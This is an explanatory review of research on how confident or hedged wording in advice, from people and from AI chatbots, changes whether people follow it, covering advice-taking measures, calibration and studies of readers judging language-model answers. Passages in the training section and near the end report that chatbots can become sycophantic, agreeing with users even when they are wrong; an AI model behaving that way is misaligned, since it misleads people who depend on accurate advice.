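# How confidence and warmth in AI answers affect whether people follow the advice

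## How researchers measure whether people take advice

People respond to how advice is delivered as well as to what it recommends. This applies to advice from humans and from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers call how certain an answer sounds its expressed confidence, which can take the form of a stated probability or of wording such as "definitely" or "I think". Warmth is the friendliness and good intent that people perceive in an advisor, or the wording that gives this impression. Psychologists have studied both features in human advisors for decades, and researchers now run similar experiments with chatbots. Many of these studies test whether a confident or warm answer persuades people even when it is wrong.

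To measure whether people take advice, researchers have to observe reliance, which means following advice in a decision. Trust, which they usually measure with a questionnaire, is an attitude, and attitudes predict reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

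### The judge-advisor experiment

Most experiments on advice use the judge-advisor system, a framework that goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The judge makes the final decision, and the advisor supplies a recommendation. The judge first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice and either keeps or revises the estimate. The difference between the first and final estimates shows how far the advice moved the judge.

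In the first experiment in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), 189 students estimated the airline distances between European capitals in kilometres. They answered ten practice questions without advice, then answered twenty more questions twice each. Two of the three groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before giving their final answer, while the third received no advice. This control group matters because people sometimes revise an estimate simply when asked to think again.

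*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes many variations on this design. Some researchers skip the first estimate, and some pay participants for accuracy or tell them how well the advisor has done so far. The advice may come from a real person, or the experimenters may write it themselves. Writing it lets them control both how often the advisor is right and how the advice sounds, as studies of delivery require.

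### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 200, receives the advice 300 and settles on 240. The judge has moved 40 of the 100 units towards the advice, so the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice, 0.5 if the judge averages the two estimates, and 1 if the judge adopts the advice completely.

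The measure cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It therefore misses some real effects of advice, since a judge may well become more confident when an advisor agrees, without changing the estimate. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the weight can be very large. If the first estimate is 200, the advice 202 and the final estimate 210, the weight is 5. Judges can also overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1, or move away from it, which gives a negative weight. Woo notes that the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice about 95% of the time, and that researchers often discard the rest. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies a typical set of rules to one summary in its appendix. It keeps only rounds in which the gap was at least five units, and limits every ratio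 to the range from 0 to 1. Such rules make averages more stable, but they also hide judges who move away from the advice. Some researchers use absolute values in the formula, so a judge who moves from 200 to 180 after advice of 300 gets the same weight, 0.2, as one who moves to 220.

The average weight given to advice can also be one that few judges use. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four earlier experiments in which judges chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of the cases and averaged the two in about a fifth. An average weight of 0.4 may therefore come from a mix of people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it and people who compromise.

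### How much weight advice deserves

A low weight is a mistake only if the advice deserved more. Bednarik and Schultze derive the best weight for a simple case, in which the two estimates are unbiased (neither person tends to guess too high or too low) and independent (one person's error gives no information about the other's). Let w be the weight on the advice. The variance of the error in the final estimate, a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth, is then

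(1 − w)² × judge's error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

and it is smallest when

w = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance).

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 40 and the advisor's 20, the variances are 1,600 and 400, and the best weight is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.8. The final estimate's error then has a standard deviation of about 17.9, lower than either person's alone. Plain averaging gives 22.4, so the judge would do better to adopt the advice outright than to average.

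Judges seldom know these variances, so Bednarik and Schultze also examined judges who misperceive the difference in ability. If a judge and an advisor are equally accurate, but the judge believes the advisor's error variance is three times the judge's own, the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.25. This removes 37.5% of the error variance, while plain averaging would remove 50%. Averaging is the safer rule when differences in ability are small or hard to detect.

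People usually move less than halfway toward the advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, which suggests that the true average is somewhat lower. People may discount advice because they overrate their own ability, or because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the advisor's.

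In the same meta-analysis, the weight judges gave to advice depended on what they believed about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Even 48% may be too little, since a real expert's advice can deserve far more than half the weight. The description was the only factor that had a clear independent effect across all the data, but the researchers left the advice's actual accuracy out of that analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results. Without a description, judges have to look for other signs of quality, and the advisor's tone is one of the few available.

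### Choices between options

Much advice concerns a choice, such as whether to accept a diagnosis, so researchers can't measure how far a person's answer moves toward the advice. They can still ask for an answer before and after showing the advice. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 participants to make two-option judgments about medical cases and football matches, showed them an AI model's recommendation, and let them choose again. Participants preferred a model whose input variables experts and an algorithm had selected together. But when the researchers assigned models at random, participants relied equally on all of them.

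The simplest measure for choices is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure also counts people who already held the same view. If a person and an AI separately answer 100 two-option questions and give the same answer to 70, agreement is 70% even if the person then ignores the AI completely. Switching is more informative because it measures how often the person changes to the AI's answer on the 30 questions where they disagreed.

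The switch rate still combines good decisions with bad ones. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses cases of initial disagreement to compute a separate rate for each. In the example, suppose the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the person switches in 14 of those and in 6 of the 10 where the AI is wrong. The switch rate is 67%, underreliance is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and overreliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

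Not all studies count this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used a broad definition of overreliance, which includes cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same answer and keeps it. Another ten counted only cases where following the advice would change whether the answer was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the two usual scores for this narrower approach. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where they began right and the advice was wrong. The person in the example scores 70% on the first and 40% on the second. Overreliance rates from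 two studies are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to judging reliance by outcomes. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person alone is right 60% of the time, and the person cannot spot the AI's errors, the best policy is to always follow the AI. Yet the outcome measure counts a person who does this as overrelying every time the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They measure separately the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Most experiments still use the outcome measure, so a high rate of overreliance does not by itself show that people behaved foolishly.

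These measures don't work well for real conversations with chatbots. A user may ask several follow-up questions, accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or get an answer that is only partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly used true-or-false questions, where a researcher can tell exactly what the advice was and whether it was correct.

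### Separating style from accuracy

Suppose a chatbot's confident answers are right 85% of the time and its hesitant ones 55% of the time, and users follow the confident ones more often. This doesn't show that the tone swayed them, because they may have recognised the better answers or learned from experience that the chatbot's confidence is informative. Experiments can have the same problem. *Adjust for Trust* used an AI whose stated confidence matched its record and an overconfident one, but the first was right 71% of the time and the second 64%. Directly comparing how far people followed each AI would mix the effects of confidence and accuracy.

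To separate the effect of style from that of accuracy, researchers can write each answer in a confident and a hesitant version and assign the versions at random, so that only the wording differs. They can also vary accuracy independently of style, so that participants see correct and incorrect advice in both styles. An experiment needs this second step to show that style affects reliance regardless of accuracy. For example, a confident tone might raise the share of participants who follow correct advice from 60% to 75% and the share who follow incorrect advice from 40% to 55%, an increase of 15 points in both cases. If it raised only the first share, it would have helped participants choose well.

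When an AI is right on most questions, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their overall score for appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice), so it matters to measure the two separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, though a moderate drop is still possible.

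### Calibration and discrimination

Whether people should heed an advisor's confidence depends on how well it tracks the truth, and it can do so in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the invented example below, three advisors each answer 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly.

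| Advisor | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| C | 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| C | 80% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Advisor A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for every answer and a listener can't use it to tell which 30 are wrong. Advisor B is calibrated and also discriminates. Advisor C is overconfident, by 9 points on one half of the questions and 30 on the other, but separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B does. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while B and C both score 0.74. A listener who knew how overconfident C was could correct for it, but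 one who took the numbers at face value would accept far too many of the answers marked 80%.

### How chatbots learn to answer

A chatbot's tone, like its knowledge, comes from training in several stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, such as questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. Next, in preference training, people compare different answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. Many developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Human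 ratings reflect what people like as well as what is correct, so preference training can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite evidence that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right.

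## Why people follow confident human advisors, and when they stop

People who know nothing about an advisor's record can still tell how sure the advisor sounds. Many assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Experiments with human advisors show that this habit is strong and that people drop it only under some conditions.

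### Evidence for the confidence heuristic

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisors who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that the two were equally accurate because they always predicted the same direction, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident advisor was 15 percentage points more confident, giving an 80% chance of a rise where the other gave 65%.

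The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Two thirds would rather have hired that advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each advisor had made, although the advisors had made the same number.

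This may not be pure bias. On each of the 18 stocks that both advisors called correctly, the overconfident advisor's figure was closer to what happened, so a student who compared them stock by stock would have seen that advisor ahead on 18 and behind on 6. The six misses were worse, but students had to weigh the sizes of the errors to notice. Sah and colleagues add that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they had little reason to make the effort.

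Earlier experiments used real advisors, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System*, Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that confident advisors were more persuasive. Woo cites this paper for the idea that judges treat confidence as a sign of general expertise and trustworthiness. The advisors chose how confident to be and earned a reward when the judge was right. As Sah and colleagues point out, the advisors' confidence correlated with their accuracy, so judges who followed it may have been using good information.

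Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether people who know more are more confident, and whether that confidence persuades others. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a crime suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect, like those police make from a witness's description, and could describe it to the partner but not show it. On the test trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one. After talking for up to two minutes, each made a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the right person, 20p if they agreed on the wrong person, and nothing if they disagreed. The better-informed partner prevailed on 61% of trials and the worse-informed partner on 32%. Students with the poor likeness picked the right face 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner,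 compared with 7% for people in a pilot study who had the same likeness and no partner.

In the second experiment, 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The better-informed partner now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. Some of that agreement would have happened without discussion. In the pilot study for this task, people with strong evidence chose the target shape 90.5% of the time and people with weak evidence 53%, so two people who never spoke would both choose it on about 48% of trials and disagree on another 48%. After discussion, pairs disagreed on only 6%, and about nine tenths of the shift to agreement favoured the better-informed partner.

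In a third experiment, 78 students did the shapes task either face to face or by instant messaging from separate rooms. The better-informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials, and there was no detectable difference between the two channels. So confidence can influence people through text alone. Timing may be one cue to confidence. Students with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who more often went first also persuaded their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Students with weak evidence sometimes prevailed, and the more dominant and less open among them were more persuasive.

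However, Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence people had, not their tone. Better-informed partners had better reasons to offer as well as more confidence, and participants were paid for agreeing even on a wrong answer. The experiments show that pairs usually end up following the person who knows more, but not how much of this comes from that person sounding sure. The effect was larger with shapes, where there was little to argue about, than with faces, where partners could compare ears and hairstyles. This fits the researchers' view that people rely on confidence most when reasons are hard to put into words.

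### When the heuristic is sound

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995 and used game theory to show that it can help two people pool what they know. Pulford and colleagues explain that, for this to work, the two people must want the same outcome, have different information, and express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence. Two friends choosing a restaurant usually meet these conditions. If one has heard good reports of a place, she will sound surer, and the other does well to agree even without hearing her reasons. A used-car dealer may also know more than the customer, but the two don't want the same outcome, because the dealer profits from the sale even if the car is bad.

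Even when advisors share the aims of the people they advise, their confidence may not match their accuracy. Woo cites a 2005 experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek in which advisors' average confidence was about 10% higher than their accuracy. In studies by Soll and Larrick (2009), pairs of people tried to identify which of the two was more accurate. They were right only half the time but were, on average, 74% certain of their choice.

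A worked example shows how much this matters. A judge faces a question with two possible answers, A and B, and thinks A is right with a probability of 70%. An advisor then recommends B with 90% confidence. Suppose that the advisor's errors are independent of the judge's and equally likely whichever answer is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

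odds on B after the advice = odds on B before the advice × (advisor's chance of being right / advisor's chance of being wrong)

The odds on B before the advice are 30/70, or about 0.43. If the advisor is right 90% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, the judge should multiply these odds by 9. The new odds are 3.86, a probability of 79%, so the judge should switch to B. If the advisor claims 90% but is right only 60% of the time, the judge should multiply the odds by 1.5. The probability of B then rises only to 39%, so the judge should stay with A. A judge who accepts both advisors' stated confidence will switch in both cases, and will be wrong in 61% of such disagreements with the overconfident advisor.

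If the judge can't tell the two advisors apart and thinks the advice is equally likely to come from either, the advisor's chance of being right is 75%, and the probability of B after the advice is 56%. So following the confident advisor is still the better choice, but only just. If overconfident advisors were much more common, the judge would do better to ignore the advice. The heuristic therefore makes sense only if people who sound confident are right often enough.

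### What happens when a confident advisor is wrong

In this example, one known error should greatly change the judge's view of the advisor. The calibrated advisor is wrong in 10% of confident answers and the overconfident advisor in 40%. After one error, the probability that this is the calibrated advisor falls from 50% to 20%, and the judge should stay with A in the next disagreement like the first one. The advisor would need four right answers to bring that probability back above 50%. An error lowers trust less when the advisor claims only 60% confidence. If the judge thinks such an advisor is equally likely to be right 60% of the time or to be guessing, one error lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 44%.

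Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that mistakes damaged confident witnesses more than hesitant ones. Jarrett (2007) describes both of their experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a key witness was either certain or unsure, and either right or wrong about when a thief had left a room. Students found the confident witness more credible if there was no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible if there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when a prosecution witness was unsure and wrong as when the witness was confident and right.

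In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one with some doubt. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so participants seem to have judged how far they could rely on each witness's confidence in general. The first experiment was small, with about a dozen students per version, but the same reversal appeared in the second, which used a different case.

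Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, offer another explanation of why confident errors harm the speaker. Listeners often can't verify what they hear, and speakers sometimes have reasons to mislead them. A speaker who sounds confident accepts a greater loss, either in reputation or through a direct penalty, if the message turns out to be unreliable. That willingness gives listeners a reason to believe the message. Woo cites this work as evidence that people think badly of advisors whose confidence is misplaced and may choose to punish them.

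Tenney and colleagues argue that listeners who catch a confident error learn that the advisor's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Vullioud and colleagues add that listeners punish the advisor for the error, which gives advisors a motive to be careful before they speak. This motive is weak if the advisor will never meet the listener again and the listener cannot warn others.

### When the track record is missing or costly to check

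Whereas Tenney and colleagues told participants about the witnesses' errors, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether an advisor was right. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received written advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The advisor was either highly confident (95% on average) or hesitant (30% on average), and either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each one.

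With this feedback, participants rated an accurate advisor as more credible if the advisor was confident (an average rating of 4.00, against 3.67 for a hesitant one). They rated an inaccurate advisor as less credible if the advisor was confident (2.23, against 2.84). Confidence had no detectable effect on how far participants moved their estimates. The weight of advice, which measures this movement, was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

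The second study had 377 participants in three conditions. After each photograph, some learned for free how accurate the advisor had been, some could pay to find out, and some could not find out. The table gives the average weight participants placed on the advice, combining accurate and inaccurate advisors.

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
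| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant. The other two differences are, and each is about half a standard deviation. However, Sah and colleagues analysed the three conditions separately, which gives weaker evidence that feedback changes the effect of confidence than comparing the conditions directly would. All the weights are well above the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across many experiments, perhaps because these participants believed the advisor had seen better pictures.

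Participants who got no feedback on the advisor's accuracy were more cautious in their ratings than in their decisions. They rated the credibility of the confident, accurate advisor at 3.54, compared with 4.41 from participants who could see that the advisor was right. Yet the two groups gave the advice almost the same weight, 0.89 and 0.84.

Checking one answer cost a lottery ticket, and participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Only 44% ever paid for feedback, and participants bought it at about 22% of opportunities. Confidence discouraged checking: 53% of those with a hesitant advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Among participants who never paid, confident advice had a weight of 0.83 and hesitant advice 0.42. Among those who did pay, the weights were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.68. This doesn't prove that feedback reduced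 the influence of confidence, because people who chose to pay may have been less swayed by it to begin with.

### Advisors who compete for listeners

An advisor who knows that listeners rarely check has a reason to exaggerate. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell. The advisors were overconfident when each was paired with a customer, and more so when they competed with other sellers.

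A press report reposted in Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) describes an experiment by Moore in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each seller was, but not what the seller had guessed. The more confident sellers found more buyers from the start, and sellers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single seller's advice.

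In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid sellers who had been wrong, but the sellers' confidence influenced them more, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts the same report. Sah and colleagues, by contrast, found that clear feedback removed most of the advantage of sounding sure. The results may differ because participants in that study followed one advisor who was right every time or wrong every time, while buyers in a market have to compare several sellers. A cautious seller may lose customers before building up a good record.

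Woo describes further evidence that advisors adjust their confidence to win influence. In experiments by Hertz and colleagues (2017), participants competed with a rival advisor for a judge's attention. They exaggerated their confidence more after the judge had chosen the rival. An advisor's tone may therefore reflect how much they want attention as well as how much they know.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

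A judge who never learns the right answer can still learn which advisors are good by comparing the advice with their own opinion, as long as their confidence in that opinion is well founded. Suppose again that a judge thinks an advisor is equally likely to be the calibrated one, who is right 90% of the time, or the overconfident one, who is right 60% of the time. If the judge is 70% sure of A and the advisor says B, the probability that the advisor is calibrated should fall from 50% to 42.5%. If the judge is 95% sure of A, it should fall to about 25%, nearly as far as after a proven error. If the judge is only guessing, it should stay at 50%.

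Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with the difficulty adjusted so that each person was right about 71% of the time. They then heard a recorded voice give advice and could revise their answer. Two of the four advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. All four sounded sure on half of their answers. At each accuracy level, one advisor was always right when sure, and the other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback.

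People gave more weight to advisors who were accurate and to those whose confidence was informative. Feedback made no detectable difference to this, although with 23 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Even after hundreds of trials, how sure the advisor sounded each time mattered more than the advisor's record. On a 0-to-1 measure of effect size, the difference between "I'm sure" and "I think" scored 0.12, compared with 0.02 for the advisor's accuracy and 0.01 for how informative their confidence was.

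Agreement is also a weak signal of accuracy when the judge is often wrong. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice* used a similar task with one advisor who was right 80% of the time and another who was right 60% of the time. Participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would be expected to agree with the two advisors 63% and 54% of the time, respectively. The advisors differed by 20 points in accuracy but only about 8 points in expected agreement.

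The bigger problem arises when the advisor and the judge make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 participants, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the participant was wrong, and a participant who was right 70% of the time should have been slightly less sure after hearing it.

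Participants without feedback put more trust in advisors who agreed with them more often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their trust ratings. Accuracy did affect their decisions, but less than agreement did. With feedback, accuracy became the main influence on trust, yet people still preferred advisors who agreed with them. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that confirmation bias may explain this, since people may give more weight to evidence that supports their view. Agreement can replace feedback only when the advisor reaches an opinion independently, because an advisor who simply repeats a person's view will always agree and provides no information.

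### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether people dislike uncertainty, which would mean that honest advisors always lose to those who hide it, in a series of studies on predicting sports results and stock prices. Woo reports that people had no aversion to advice that gave a range of outcomes or described one outcome as more likely than another. They were even more interested in returning to an advisor who gave such advice. But they rated advisors lower for declaring low confidence by saying "I'm not sure".

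Advisors can express uncertainty about an event or about their own knowledge. An expert can say with complete confidence that "the home team has a 70% chance of winning," because the uncertainty is about the match. An advisor who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" is expressing self-doubt, which suggests that someone else might know better. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, the hesitant advisor claimed to be about 30% confident in a particular answer. This is closer to admitting a lack of knowledge, so if people penalize that advisor, it does not show that they reject probabilities.

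Price and Stone's results fit this pattern less well. Both of their advisors gave probabilities, but students preferred the one whose figures were further from 50%. People may accept a forecast that allows for uncertainty and still prefer a bolder one when they have two to compare.

How people judge uncertainty also depends on the setting. Woo reviews studies in which investors found financial forecasts more credible when given as a range instead of a single figure, and in which the public was more willing to accept findings on climate change when uncertainty was stated openly. On topics such as immigration and the labelling of genetically modified food, expressing uncertainty had no effect or a small negative one. When people know that outcomes are hard to predict, an advisor who is very precise can look less competent.

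*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless other cues suggest that the situation is very certain. Advisors who made several predictions could also appear more expert by varying their confidence, even if this made them less confident on average. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to prefer the overconfident advisor more than other students did.

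An unsure advisor can also make people less confident in their own answers. In some of Woo's experiments, the advisor expressed doubt even though the available evidence was clear. The people receiving the advice often became less confident even when the advisor agreed with them, most consistently when they had been much more confident than an expert advisor. In five other experiments, however, they paid little attention to whether the advisor's wording suited the kind of uncertainty in the task, so people may notice doubt without considering where it comes from.

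### Which corrections work for a chatbot user

Chatbot users sometimes get clear feedback. A programmer can run the code a chatbot wrote, and someone fixing a tap can see whether it still leaks. Advice about health, law or investments is harder to judge, because the outcome may come much later and depend partly on luck. Users can check such advice against other sources, but this takes time, and they often asked a chatbot to save time. Their position is then much like that of the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who had to pay for feedback. Few of those participants paid when the advisor sounded confident.

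Users also need to remember both the right answers and the errors they find. In the earlier example, the advisor claims to be right 90% of the time, and the judge starts out thinking that a true rate of 60% is just as likely. The judge would need to see six right answers in a row to be 90% sure that the claim is true. If the advisor claims 95% and the alternative is 85%, the judge needs 20 right answers in a row, because the gap is smaller. Few users keep such a tally. Their questions also range over many subjects, and a good record on recipes is weak evidence of accuracy on tax law. By the time a user has learned how far to rely on one model, the developer may have replaced it.

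Reputation protects users less when the advisor is a chatbot than when it is a person. A chatbot has no career or standing to lose when it gives a confident wrong answer. The company behind it can lose standing and customers after a widely reported failure, but most errors happen in private conversations, where one disappointed user makes little difference to the company. Companies also compete for users, and Radzevick and Moore's results suggest that competition can reward confidence more than accuracy. Large customers are better protected because they can test several models on questions with known answers before choosing one.

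Users who have none of this can still compare a chatbot's answer with what they already believe. That comparison is less useful when the chatbot is sycophantic, because it will agree with a user's stated opinion even when the user is wrong. Agreement is more informative if the user asks the question before revealing an opinion, although the user and the chatbot may still share a mistake that comes from the same sources.

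## How the wording of a model's answer changes trust in it

Users who can't check a chatbot's answer have to judge it from the text. A hedge such as "I'm not sure", a percentage or a long explanation may change how much they trust it. But a hedge can lower trust without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones or make better decisions. Even getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't guarantee better decisions.

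Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and picks the opposite answer the rest of the time. The user is then right on 66 questions: 63 from accepting right answers and 3 from rejecting wrong ones. If the developer adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, the user might accept only 70% of them. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers the user accepts, falls from 90% to 70%, but the user is right on only 58 questions. If the hedge instead appears mostly on wrong answers, the user might still accept 90% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones, and would be right on 75 questions.

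### What readers can tell from an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. A model generates text by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to 100%, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For short trivia questions, which had no answer options, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

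The 301 participants did not see these figures. Each read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read answers whose wording and length the researchers had varied.

The table gives the results. To find the calibration error, the researchers grouped judgments by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. An error of 0.264 is an average gap of about 26 percentage points. A discrimination score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

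| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
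| Discrimination | GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When one answer was right and another was wrong, a model's own confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. People who read the model's default explanations were more confident in the right answer about six times in ten, only slightly better than guessing. The experiments did not detect better judgment among people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly.

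Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the experiment included more hard questions than usual, to cover every level of model confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The harder questions can't explain readers' poor discrimination, which doesn't depend on how confident a reader is on average.

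All three models are old, and current ones answer many more questions like these correctly, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today. How readers respond to hedges and length depends less on the model, so those results are more likely to hold.

### Hedges, length and matched wording

For the varied answers, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each version came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, readers' confidence rose clearly with each step in stated certainty, so people notice hedges and adjust for them. But because every answer could appear with any of the three levels, a hedge in this experiment did not show whether the answer was right.

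Readers also had more confidence in GPT-3.5's answers with long explanations (median 115 words) than in those with short ones (median 34 words), and the least in answers with no explanation (about 9 words). But the extra text did not help them spot errors, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The researchers conclude that readers judged the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

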